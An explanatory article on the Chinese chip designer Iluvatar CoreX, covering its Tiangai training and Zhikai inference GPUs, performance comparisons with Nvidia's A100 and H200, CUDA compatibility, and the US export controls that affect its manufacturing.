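# Iluvatar CoreX and its Tiangai 100 AI training chip

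## The company and the Tiangai 100 training chip

Iluvatar CoreX (天数智芯, Tianshu Zhixin) is a Shanghai company that designs AI chips. Its products are general-purpose graphics processing units (GPGPUs), chips with many parallel arithmetic units that programmers can use for AI and scientific work as well as graphics. The company sells a Tiangai (天垓), or TG, series for training, the long computation that sets a model's parameters from data, and a Zhikai (智铠), or ZK, series for inference, which is running the trained model to answer requests. It had 759 full-time employees at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026.

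A computer's central processor handles decisions and coordination, while a graphics processor applies the same arithmetic to a great deal of data at once. Cheng explains in *Iluvatar CoreX becomes first Chinese GPGPU firm to gain HKEX listing approval* that developers found they could rewrite many problems outside graphics as operations on large matrices and run them on a graphics processor. Neural networks consist largely of such operations, so graphics processors came to be used for AI.

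Iluvatar is fabless, meaning it designs chips but owns no chip factory. Its chips are made under contract by a foundry, a firm that manufactures other companies' designs. The finished processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data much faster than ordinary memory could.

### Founding and leadership

Li Yunpeng, who had spent ten years at the US software company Oracle, founded Iluvatar in December 2015. (Clarke, in *Chinese startup launches ‘Big Island’ 7nm AI GPU*, gives 2013.) The company began designing its first GPGPU in 2018 and hired people from established graphics firms for the project. Sun Yile, now the director responsible for chip development, joined in January 2018 as a senior hardware engineer after eleven years at the Shanghai subsidiary of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors.

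The company has changed leaders more than once. Cai Quangen was chairman in January 2021, when the company announced its first chip. Diao Shijing became chairman and chief executive that May. He came from Tsinghua Unigroup, a large and heavily indebted Chinese semiconductor group, where he had been co-president since 2018. Before that, he was a director general in China's industry ministry.

The authorities took Diao away on 16 July 2022 as part of an investigation of Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, according to several people familiar with the matter cited in Caixin's *Two More Unigroup Executives Placed Under Investigation* (2022). TechNode's *Tsinghua Unigroup former executive Diao Shijing under investigation* (2022) and the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* also reported this, but both relied on Caixin and so don't independently confirm it.

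Gai Lujiang now holds both posts. He trained as an accountant, worked at PricewaterhouseCoopers and Deloitte, and spent four years as head of risk control at a Beijing investment firm. He joined Iluvatar in July 2020 and its board that October, and was already there when Diao arrived.

Iluvatar CoreX had raised 1.2 billion yuan (about US$184 million) by the time it announced the Tiangai 100, and in July 2022 it announced that it had raised more than 1 billion yuan in further investment. It planned to spend part of the new money on the second and third generations of its training chip.

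### From design to launch

Published accounts differ on when the first chip appeared, mostly because they count from different events. Clarke's report gives the early dates, which come from Zheng Jinshan, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Engineers started the design in 2018 under the name Big Island, or BI. The company sent the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out, in May 2020. Chips came back in November, and the company had one running in December. Nearly 100 performance and validation tests followed.

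Iluvatar CoreX announced the chip in January 2021. It launched the chip commercially as the Tiangai 100 in March 2021, according to a company press release carried in Barchart's *Iluvatar CoreX's Hong Kong IPO*. The company has not always kept to this chronology, as Cheng's article from late 2025 dates the first chip's power-on to 2021. The product is also called TG Gen 1, BI-V100 and, in some English translations, "TianYuan 100".

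Iluvatar describes itself as the first Chinese company to mass-produce a 7-nanometre GPGPU and put it to use. Cheng reports this claim, which the company attributes to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. Cheng's article appeared "in partnership with Iluvatar CoreX", so it is closer to a company statement than to outside confirmation. The claim covers only general-purpose GPUs, not processors that Chinese firms designed solely for neural networks, and it does not concern where the chips were made. The company did not name its foundry at the launch, but Clarke inferred from the type of packaging that it was TSMC of Taiwan.

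### What the specifications mean for training

The Tiangai 100 came out as a card for standard server slots and as a module for denser machines. *China Readies Its First 7nm ‘Big Island’ GPU For Cloud Computing* (Mujtaba) gives the fullest early list of its specifications. The table compares them with those of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time. The A100 figures are from the technical description NVIDIA (2020) published with the chip, except the 400-watt figure, which is from Mujtaba.

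| | Tiangai 100 | Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | Tiangai 100 as share of A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 7nm | 7nm | |
| Transistors | 24 billion | 54.2 billion | 44% |
| Memory (HBM2) | 32 GB | 40 GB | 80% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 1.555 TB/s | 77% |
| Peak on 32-bit numbers (FP32), without tensor cores | 37 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS | 190% |
| Peak on 16-bit numbers (FP16) | 147 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS | 47% |
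| Power | 300 W | 400 W | 75% |

"7nm" refers to a manufacturing generation. Newer generations fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy per operation. Both chips are 7nm, so neither had an advantage from a newer generation.

Chip designers use transistors to build arithmetic units and on-chip memory, and the Tiangai 100 has fewer than half as many as Nvidia's A100. Its peak FP16 speed is 6.1 TFLOPS per billion transistors, compared with 5.8 for the A100. By this crude measure, Iluvatar's design is at least as efficient as Nvidia's, and the A100's higher peak speed comes with a much larger chip.

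Power matters because a training run can keep a room full of cards busy for weeks, and the operator pays for electricity and cooling. The Tiangai 100 is a 300-watt card and the A100 a 400-watt one, but at peak FP16 speed the Tiangai 100 delivers about 0.49 TFLOPS per watt, compared with about 0.78 for the A100. The same amount of arithmetic would therefore use more energy on the Iluvatar card.

Memory size determines how much of a model fits on one card. In a common training method, each parameter takes up 16 bytes: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB before it has processed any text, which requires at least four Tiangai 100 cards or three 40 GB A100s. The cards must also exchange results at every training step. The server slot that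 the Tiangai 100 uses carries up to 64 GB per second, whereas the A100 has a separate link to neighbouring cards that carries 600 GB per second in total.

TFLOPS stands for trillions of arithmetic operations per second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. A single Tiangai 100 would need about eleven months to do this if the model fit in its memory and the chip could sustain its peak of 147 TFLOPS.

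### The comparison with the A100

At the announcement, the company said the chip had twice the performance of products then on the market. PC Gamer's *New Chinese 7nm GPU rivals Nvidia and AMD for performance* compared the chip's 147 TFLOPS with 77.97 for the A100, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. In the same sentence, however, it listed a further 312 TFLOPS from the A100's "Tensor cores", which makes the A100 the faster chip.

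Tensor cores are units in Nvidia's chips that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, whereas ordinary arithmetic units work through them one at a time. The A100's peak speed at FP16 is 78 TFLOPS without the tensor cores and 312 with them, and Nvidia's datasheet confirms the higher figure. That figure is the relevant one for training, because training consists mostly of matrix multiplication and Nvidia advised in 2020 that training in 16-bit mixed precision on the tensor cores was fastest. The Tiangai 100's peak of 147 TFLOPS is 47 per cent of it.

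Nvidia also advertises 624 TFLOPS, which would cut the share to 24 per cent. That figure applies only when half the values in the model's matrices are zeros, arranged in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. Nvidia described using this method in training as an area of active research, so 312 TFLOPS is the fairer comparison.

The Tiangai 100 leads Nvidia's A100 in plain 32-bit arithmetic, 37 TFLOPS to 19.5, which would benefit some scientific programs. The lead matters little in AI training, because the A100 by default runs 32-bit matrix operations on its tensor cores, at slightly reduced precision and up to 156 TFLOPS. AMD's MI100, the other rival in the launch coverage, leads the Tiangai 100 at FP16, 184.6 TFLOPS to 147, but trails it in bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in training, 92.3 to 147.

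These ratios don't determine how long a training run takes, because a peak rate assumes that every arithmetic unit has work in every cycle, and in practice the units often wait for data. To run at its peak, the Tiangai 100 must perform about 122 operations on each byte it fetches from memory (147 trillion operations divided by 1.2 trillion bytes). For the A100 the number is about 200. Large matrix multiplications can exceed both numbers because they reuse each value many times. Other steps, such as adding two arrays or updating the running averages, do only a few operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. On those steps the Tiangai 100 should run at about 77 per cent of the A100's speed, compared with 47 per cent when both chips run at their peak rates.

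Too little memory can also hold back a fast chip. *H2* (2025), a study of training on mixed clusters of more than 1,000 chips, tested four unnamed types of AI chip with a 100-billion-parameter model, using 256 chips of each type. One of the four has more computing power than the A100 but is short of memory. Engineers using such a chip must spread the model over more cards or discard intermediate results and compute them again, and both take extra time. Software can also limit performance, because a chip can't get near its peak rate until someone has written efficient code for each operation. The next section explains how Nvidia's CUDA programming platform bears on this.

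### What the chip has trained

The published measurements of training runs on the Tiangai 100 date from 2022 and 2023. They are better evidence than the chip's specifications, but they cover only the first generation of Iluvatar chips, of which there are now three.

d.run's *Illuvatar*, a page of reports reprinted from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx, reports the company's claim that nearly a hundred clients had trained more than 200 types of model on the chip in its first year. (The page dates this item to April 2024, but the item places the chip's March 2021 release in the previous year, so it must be from 2022.) The company also said the chip performed close to mainstream international products on three standard networks: ResNet50 for classifying images, SSD for finding objects in them and BERT for processing text. The item gives no training times to support this comparison.

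Nvidia published more detailed results for the same three networks in the 2021 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. It reported 219 minutes for ResNet-50, 66.5 for SSD and 169.2 for BERT. These figures are the times on a server with eight A100s, multiplied by eight, so the server took about 27, 8 and 21 minutes. Nvidia's engineers had tuned the software heavily for the benchmark, and an ordinary customer would have seen slower runs, but a rival could still compare its own chip against these times. The Tiangai 100 announcement didn't give enough detail for such a comparison.

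Outsiders have had some access to the chip through OpenI, a Chinese open-source community that offers computing time on it. OpenI's page, *天数智芯天垓100通用GPU训练加速卡*, lists code for training ResNet50, a small model by present standards, in PyTorch, TensorFlow and the Chinese framework PaddlePaddle. The listing is evidence that the chip works with ordinary tools, but it has little bearing on how well the chip handles large language models.

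For those, the main evidence is a project with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that released the Aquila family of language models. Iluvatar announced the results at BAAI's conference on 10 June 2023. BAAI designed the algorithms and the training software, Iluvatar supplied the cards and built the cluster, and a third firm provided storage and networking. They further trained Aquila-7B, an existing model with 7 billion parameters, on program code so that it could write C, Java and Python from descriptions in Chinese. The cluster ran stably for 19 days and processed 87,000 tokens per second. According to the announcement, it matched an A100 cluster in how well the model learned, how fast it trained, and how closely speed scaled with the number of cards. The announcement also claimed that the cluster was more stable than the A100 one.

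There is good reason to believe that the run took place. BAAI released the resulting model, AquilaCode-7B-TS, together with a sister model from Nvidia hardware. The institute's model card, in the copy at AlphaNeural's *Aquila 7B*, lists "Tianshu-BI-V100" as the chip for the first and the A100 for the second. (The English description beside it credits Horizon Robotics, a different Chinese chip company. This looks like a translator's slip, given the hardware entry in the same row.)

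The claim of equal speed is harder to accept, because the report of the announcement omits the number of cards. Running 87,000 tokens per second through a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 3,650 TFLOPS, at six operations per parameter per token. Twenty-five Tiangai 100s could supply that only if they all ran at their peak, which no real cluster does.

BAAI's later work on Nvidia hardware suggests a more realistic rate. The *Aquila2 Technical Report* (2024) reports roughly 666 tokens per second per A100 for a 34-billion-parameter model. By the same rule, that is 136 TFLOPS per chip, or 44 per cent of the A100's peak. If the Tiangai 100 cluster ran at the same efficiency, it had about 57 cards.

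A single Tiangai 100 would have to sustain 92 per cent of its peak for days to match a single A100 running at 136 TFLOPS, which is very unlikely. The announcement may have compared clusters with different numbers of cards, or the A100 cluster may have been running well below the speed BAAI later achieved with a larger model and newer software. Either would make the statement true without the two chips being equally fast. The claim that the model learned equally well is more believable, because it depends on the chip computing correctly and hardly at all on its speed.

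Iluvatar also presented the run as proof that its hardware could support training models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Nineteen days without a breakdown is a respectable test of reliability, but the model had only 7 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of 50 Tiangai 100 cards before training started. Engineers would have to split the model into many pieces and constantly pass data between them, and a 7-billion-parameter model requires much less of both. The project also started from an existing model, so it did not include the longer job of training one from scratch.

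BAAI went back to Nvidia hardware for its main next-generation models. It trained Aquila2-7B on 88 A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, and Aquila2-34B on 512 A100s. An experimental 70-billion-parameter model ran on a cluster of A100s and A800s.

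## The Zhikai 100 inference chip, CUDA compatibility and later chips

In 2022, Iluvatar introduced a separate chip for inference, the Zhikai 100 (ZK Gen 1). According to Cheng, the company describes it as China's first GPGPU specifically for inference. A variant, ZK Gen 1X, followed, and by late 2025 Iluvatar was selling both.

### How an inference chip differs

Running a finished model doesn't require gradients or running averages, so memory use falls from the 16 bytes per parameter needed in training to two. The operator can reduce this to one byte by converting the parameters to 8-bit integers, which means rounding each value to one of 256 levels and keeping a scaling factor for each block of values. A 7-billion-parameter model then takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter or 7 GB at one, and fits on one card. The rounding does little harm to most finished models but more in training,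 because a single adjustment to a parameter is often smaller than the gap between two levels.

Memory speed also limits how fast a chip can run a language model. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. At the Tiangai 100's 1.2 TB per second, a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form can generate at most about 86 tokens per second for a single user, however fast the arithmetic units are. In 8-bit form the limit is about 171. When many people use the model at once, the chip can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's request, so arithmetic speed matters again.

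In its 2025 annual report, Iluvatar CoreX lists two features of the Zhikai series, stronger integer units and "optimized data channels". For the Tiangai series, the company instead emphasises computing cores, memory and support for clusters of many cards. It plans for the next Zhikai chips to handle even lower-precision numbers.

### What "CUDA-compatible" can mean

Most customers for either chip already have software that runs on Nvidia hardware through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Programmers use an extended form of C++ to write kernels, which are functions that the GPU runs in thousands of parallel threads. Nvidia supplies a compiler, libraries of ready-made kernels for common operations, and a runtime that moves data and launches the kernels. TecStudio's *Iluvatar CoreX diz que GPU Tiangai 300 supera NVIDIA H200* (2026) calls CUDA a decisive advantage for Nvidia in China and reports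 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent prefer Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 card to Huawei's Ascend 950PR for inference.

A rival chip can be compatible with CUDA at three levels:

- **Binary compatibility** means that a compiled Nvidia program runs unchanged. Nvidia's compiler produces machine code for particular Nvidia chips, often along with an intermediate code called PTX that Nvidia's driver can translate later. A rival would have to translate one or the other, and replace Nvidia's closed libraries.
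- **Source compatibility** means that the rival's own compiler accepts the same CUDA source code and produces machine code for the rival's chip. The customer needs the source and has to recompile it.
- **Framework compatibility** means that a program written in PyTorch or a similar framework runs because the framework passes each operation to the rival's libraries. The chip need not support CUDA at all, but any kernels that the customer wrote in CUDA are lost.

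Iluvatar's own descriptions suggest source compatibility as well as framework compatibility. According to the annual report, the software platform that the company launched in 2025 has "native compatibility" with the industry's mainstream GPU programming models, which in practice must mean mainly CUDA. The report cites faster "code migration" and good performance from the "resulting compiled code", wording consistent with recompilation. It also mentions a proprietary instruction set, so Nvidia's machine code could not run on the chips without translation. The OpenI code listing is evidence of framework compatibility.

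The hardware also makes recompilation plausible. Iluvatar CoreX's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* describes the company's newest training chip as a SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads") design. In this model, the programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the chip applies them to many threads at once. CUDA kernels are written for this model.

Nvidia's licence for the CUDA development kit forbids users to decompile or disassemble the kit's output in order to translate it for other companies' chips. The clause doesn't obviously apply to programmers who compile their own source code with another company's compiler, because they aren't translating anything the kit produced. Iluvatar's annual report suggests that it relies mainly on this kind of recompilation, which would avoid the clause. Customers who bought a compiled program without its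 source code can't recompile it.

### Moving a small program

Suppose a hospital has a PyTorch program that classifies scans. It consists of a few hundred lines of Python, a file of trained parameters, and one custom CUDA kernel of perhaps thirty lines. The kernel sums each row of a matrix and divides the row by the total. The hospital's programmer wrote it because doing both steps in one pass reduces memory accesses.

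The Python code and the parameter file should carry over. The program runs on the PyTorch device named "cuda", and a rival chipmaker can supply a version of PyTorch that uses this name for its own chip, as AMD does. The standard layers need no editing because PyTorch calls Nvidia's libraries for them on an Nvidia card and would call Iluvatar's on an Iluvatar card. The results may differ in the last digits because the two libraries add numbers in a different order, so the hospital should check the program's accuracy on scans with known diagnoses.

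The custom kernel was compiled to Nvidia machine code on the old machine, and that code can't run on the new one. The programmer has to recompile the kernel with Iluvatar's compiler, and it may still give wrong results. Nvidia chips run threads in groups of 32, and programmers often write that number into the code that adds up a row. AMD's data-centre chips use groups of 64. On a chip with a different group size, such a kernel can compile without errors but leave some values out of the total. The programmer can avoid this by having the code look up the chip's group size instead of assuming it. Any part of the kernel written directly in PTX to control Nvidia's tensor cores would need rewriting.

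The next step is to tune the kernel, because its programmer chose the number of threads and the amount of data to hold on the chip to suit an Nvidia card. The same choices may leave much of an Iluvatar card idle, so the kernel would give the right answers but run slowly.

Iluvatar says that tuning an application also takes longer than moving it in its customers' projects. It told the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, in *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*, that moving an application usually takes less than an hour and tuning it takes from several days to a week. The company now uses AI agents for part of this work. They read performance measurements, propose new versions of a kernel, and compile and test them on the chip. In one demonstration, setting up a complete model service took about 20 minutes, down from about an hour.

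### How much the porting claims measure

In May 2022, *异构计算* (许, 2022) quoted Guo Wei, then an Iluvatar vice-president, as saying that software for China's general-purpose computing chips was difficult and slow to develop. He also said that most of the chips had not yet been tested on a large scale in the market and that an ecosystem had not yet formed around them.

By the time of its share offering, Iluvatar was promising "minimal code modification" and an almost "out-of-the-box" experience in a press release carried by Barchart. "Minimal" doesn't specify how many lines must change, and even a line count would be a poor measure of the work involved. In the hospital's program, changing one constant was a tiny edit, but someone first had to discover that the constant was wrong.

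According to the annual report, the 2025 platform improved code migration efficiency by more than 80 per cent. The report doesn't define efficiency or describe the programs involved. A job that used to take ten hours would now take about five and a half if efficiency means work done per hour, or two if it means time saved. The report also credits the company's new libraries with a general speed gain of more than 20 per cent over their previous version, which doesn't show how they compare with Nvidia's.

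DeepSpark, Iluvatar's open-source community, offers models already ported to the company's chips, and had more than 650 of them by the 2026 interim results. That total counts a small image classifier the same as a large language model, and it doesn't measure how fast the models run. Customers who want the latest models may care more about how soon Iluvatar ports new releases. *天数智芯发布新一代通用GPU旗舰产品天垓300*, a notice in the Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报, links to a report that Iluvatar had the Hunyuan Hy3 model running on the day of its release in July 2026.

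All these figures come from the company. The closest things to outside experience are BAAI's training run and the OpenI listing, both of which involve the Tiangai 100. They are good evidence that other people's code can run on Iluvatar hardware, but they don't show how much work that took.

### From the Tiangai 150 to the Tiangai 300

Iluvatar's second training chip, the Tiangai 150 or TG Gen 2, followed in 2023. In January 2026, shortly after its listing, the company published a plan for four further chip architectures, which Tom's Hardware's *Newly-listed Chinese chipmaker targets beating Nvidia Rubin platform in just two years* sets out. Iluvatar named them after stars in the Big Dipper and measured each against a generation of Nvidia chips:

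| Architecture | Iluvatar's claim or target |
|---|---|
| Tianshu (天枢) | Already ahead of Hopper |
| Tianxuan | A competitor to Blackwell |
| Tianji | Ahead of Blackwell in 2026 |
| Tianquan | Ahead of Rubin by 2027 |

Hopper was the generation cloud companies wanted most in 2023. Blackwell followed, and Rubin chips entered mass production in January 2026, according to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Challenges Nvidia in Three-Year Development Plan* (2026).

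Iluvatar supported its claim for Tianshu with its own tests, in which the design ran the language model DeepSeek V3 about 20 per cent faster than Hopper on average. It also claimed that Tianshu effectively uses more than 90 per cent of its computing resources. BAAI's A100s reached 44 per cent of their peak in training, so the two percentages probably measure different things.

The first Tianshu chip, the Tiangai 300, did not come out until 19 July 2026, so the January result probably came from pre-release chips or a simulation. In its interim results, the company calls the new product TG Gen 4. At the launch, Iluvatar claimed that the chip was 10 per cent ahead of Hopper in running Cosmos3, a model that simulates physical scenes, and that the wait for the first word of an answer in agent tasks was about 20 per cent shorter, according to 钛媒体's *天数智芯WAIC发布新一代通用GPU旗舰天垓300，对标Hopper* (2026).

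The Tiangai 300 has 144 GB of memory, four and a half times as much as the Tiangai 100, and supports numbers as short as 4 bits. Much of its design concerns two features of current language models, attention and mixture-of-experts (MoE). In attention, the model compares each token with the earlier ones, which requires large matrix multiplications and a step called softmax that matrix units do poorly. The Tiangai 300 runs the two on separate units at the same time. In an MoE model, each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. This saves arithmetic but breaks the work into small matrices and adds traffic between cards. Iluvatar says it optimised the chip to handle the small matrices and the added traffic.

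### The tests against Nvidia's H200

On 28 October 2026, Iluvatar showed the Tiangai 300 to the Chinese press beside an Nvidia H200, a Hopper chip with 141 GB of memory. It also published results from its own laboratory and one result from Shanghai INESA, a state-owned company. The live image test in the table comes from ServerNews' *Iluvatar CoreX заявила, что ИИ-ускоритель Tiangai 300 обошёл NVIDIA H200* (2026), and the rest comes from 快科技's *国产GPU迈出一大步！天数智芯天垓300实测反超NVIDIA H200* (2026). "64K" means a text of about 64,000 tokens.

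| Workload and setting | Tiangai 300 result | Source of result |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole-system output per card | 1.05 times the H200 | INESA, July |
| Attention step, 64K | 1.05 times the H200 | Iluvatar laboratory |
| GLM-5.3, MoE output at equal user experience, 64K | 1.15 times the H200 | Iluvatar laboratory |
| Agent tasks, 8K to 128K, wait for first token | 10–30% shorter than the H200 | Iluvatar laboratory |
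| Multimodal generation, output | 2–5% above the H200 | Iluvatar laboratory |
| Recommendation, output | 21% above the H200 | Iluvatar laboratory |
| Images from text, output | 0.101 per second; H200 0.086 | Live demonstration |
| Training Qwen3-32B on 8 cards at 8-bit precision | 1.33 times the H100, per card | Live demonstration |

INESA's 5 per cent deserves the most weight because it is the only figure from outside the company. INESA tested four models in three kinds of use, with some cards processing users' prompts and others generating the answers. The per-card figure is the whole system's output divided by the number of cards. This measures a working service, which is closer to what a customer buys than a peak rate is. However, 雷峰网 attributes the figure to Iluvatar's disclosure, and the margin is small enough that different settings could reverse it. It is also well below the 20 per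 cent advantage over Hopper that Iluvatar claimed in January, although that claim was based on a different set of models.

Failures on the H200 may account for most of the Tiangai 300's 17 per cent lead in the live image test. The Tiangai 300 completed every task and the H200 completed 87.5 per cent, consistent with one failure in eight. If the rates count only finished images, an H200 with no failures would have produced about 0.098 per second, reducing the lead to 3 per cent. That agrees with the laboratory's range for multimodal generation. The Tiangai 300 also took 0.64 seconds longer than the H200 to complete the same task.

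In the training test, Iluvatar compared the chip with the H100, an earlier Hopper chip with similar arithmetic speed to the H200 but only 80 GB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 512 GB. Split across eight chips, that would leave 16 GB on each H100 for intermediate results, compared with 80 GB on each Tiangai 300. Training at 8-bit precision changes these numbers somewhat, but the H100s may well have had to work in smaller batches or compute some results twice. Memory would have limited H200s much less, so the 33 per cent lead can't be assumed to hold against them.

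快科技 and 雷峰网 do not report the number of simultaneous users, the numerical precision of the inference tests, the Nvidia software used on the H200 or either chip's power draw. The number of users alone can greatly change a result. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributed article from December 2026, compared two AI cards and found a gap of 7 per cent with 8 users and 64 per cent with 256. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) limits the lead to "selected" workloads.

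It is also unclear what Iluvatar counts as one chip. The company sells a cabinet, the IXL144, that it says holds 144 GPUs and about 10.1 TB of memory. If each GPU had 144 GB, the total would be more than 20 TB. The stated total fits 72 cards with 144 GB each, so each Tiangai 300 card may hold two 72 GB processors. In that case, the tests compared two Iluvatar processors with one from Nvidia. A customer might not mind if the card's price and power consumption were competitive. Iluvatar says the cabinet cuts the cost per million useful tokens by about 40 per cent compared with mainstream international systems.

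Much of the competition is now over cabinets of this kind. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, are also competing with whole systems.

The H200 is a natural comparison for a Chinese buyer because it is the most advanced Nvidia chip that US rules allow into China, according to TecStudio. Nvidia has two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Iluvatar's roadmap included an architecture that would overtake Blackwell in 2026, but the Tiangai 300 uses the architecture meant to compete with Hopper. According to the interim results, the next Tiangai chip was still in development.

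## Manufacturing and US export controls

Iluvatar relies on other companies, many of them foreign, to turn its designs into finished cards. US export rules apply to several of the manufacturing steps, even when the work takes place in Taiwan or South Korea.

### From design software to finished card

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out billions of transistors and checks that the circuit will work. Three US-based firms dominate the market: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. They usually license their programs for a fixed period and unlock them with a digital key, so a chip designer can lose access to software already on its computers. In December 2024, the US government clarified its controls on these keys, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published by the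 Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

The foundry makes the processors using some equipment from US companies. Under the US "foreign direct product" rules, a chip made abroad can be subject to US export controls if the plant uses certain US technology, software or machinery. The US government can therefore stop a Taiwanese foundry from delivering a chip to Shanghai.

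The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The United States added export controls on some types of HBM in December 2024. These controls apply to memory stacks sold separately, but once a packaging company has joined the stacks to a processor, the rules for processors apply instead.

In advanced packaging, the processor and its memory sit side by side on a finely wired base, which is then mounted on a larger substrate. Most substrates for large processors contain an insulating film called ABF. Japan's Ajinomoto has more than 95 per cent of the ABF market, according to *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026). In August 2026, Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply by 30 per cent, after Beijing restricted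 exports of rare earths. Chinese producers meet less than 5 per cent of the country's demand for the film, so Chinese packaging companies could run short of it even without a new US rule.

Finally, an assembler fixes the packaged chip to a circuit board and adds power regulators and cooling. Many Chinese companies can do this, so this step is the least exposed to foreign pressure.

### The foundry behind the Tiangai 100

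Clarke's inference that TSMC made the Tiangai 100 is reasonable. When Iluvatar sent the design for manufacture in May 2020, only TSMC and Samsung were making 7nm chips in volume for outside customers. The chip also used CoWoS, TSMC's own packaging technology. Another foundry could have made the processor and sent it to TSMC for packaging, but that would have been unusual.

Later accounts are consistent with this inference but don't confirm it. The AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Climbs in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) describes the company as heavily reliant on foreign technology for design and fabrication, but doesn't name a foundry.

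### How the US rules measure the chip

The main US limit on AI chips uses total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Tiangai 100 scores 2,352 at FP16 (147 × 16) and 1,184 at FP32 (37 × 32), and the higher result counts. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 (312 × 16).

A data-centre chip falls into 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. The density test makes it harder to avoid the limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one.

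The Tiangai 100 has about half the TPP needed to meet the first test, so its category depends on its area:

| Area of the processor | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 397 mm² | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| About 397 to 735 mm² | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b, a less tightly controlled category |
| More than 735 mm² | Below 3.2 | Neither |

The Tiangai 100's transistor count gives a rough estimate of its die area. Nvidia's A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², or about 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, the Tiangai 100's 24 billion transistors would take up about 366 mm², and its performance density would be 6.4, which puts it in the top category. The estimate is too rough to settle the classification, however, because the chip would drop into the category below if Iluvatar packed its transistors only 8 per cent less tightly than Nvidia.

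None of these limits existed when Iluvatar launched the chip in March 2021. The first US controls of this kind, in October 2022, also used a figure of 4,800 but had no density test. The Bureau changed the measure in October 2023, after learning that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as useful for training AI models as controlled ones. The revised rule was the first that could have covered the Tiangai 100.

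### The foundry rule of January 2025

A foundry can't easily tell how fast a customer's chip will be, because it may have no right to examine the design in detail and the design files don't readily show the speed. The Bureau had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Tiangai 100 has fewer than half that number, yet it may belong in the top category. The Bureau concluded that chips below 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits. It also worried that a customer might order a modest chip from a foundry and have another company package it into a faster product.

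Under the January 2025 rule, foundries and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip made with a 16/14nm or newer process is in category 3A090.a, and so needs a licence, unless they can overcome that presumption. The rule took effect on 16 January, and companies had to comply with its new requirements from 31 January.

One way to overcome the presumption is for the chip to come from a trusted designer. The Bureau initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia and AMD, and gave temporary status to other designers from Taiwan and some partner countries if they supplied information about themselves. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can't qualify. The Bureau reasoned that such a company might be pressured to give foundries false information.

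A Chinese designer could still overcome the presumption if the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and a trusted company confirmed the count. That company could be the foundry, if it packaged the chip outside China, or one of 24 approved packaging firms. The approved firms include TSMC and ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, and none has its headquarters in China.

The rule estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the processor by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process could fit into each square millimetre. This gives a higher figure than the designer's count because real chips never use all that room. TSMC's 7nm process can fit roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so a 366 mm² processor would count as having about 33 billion and would fail, although the designer's count for the Tiangai 100, 24 billion, is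 low enough to pass. A chip that passed would still need a licence if its actual performance put it in the top category.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in China and other countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. The change took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

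### The interruption of 2024–25

Iluvatar lost its chip packaging service from November 2024 to February 2025 and then resumed packaging with an "alternative foundry", according to the AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks $475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025). The timeline puts the share offering a year too early, so its details need some caution, but the digest with Caixin's later article gives the same dates for the interruption. Neither the timeline nor the later digest names the company that stopped packaging the chips or the one that took over, and neither gives the cost of the interruption.

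The dates overlap with several changes in US policy and in TSMC's business:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | TSMC reportedly tells Chinese customers that it will stop making their AI chips at 7nm and below; Iluvatar's packaging interruption begins |
| 2 December 2024 | The United States announces controls on some types of HBM |
| 16 January 2025 | The foundry rule takes effect |
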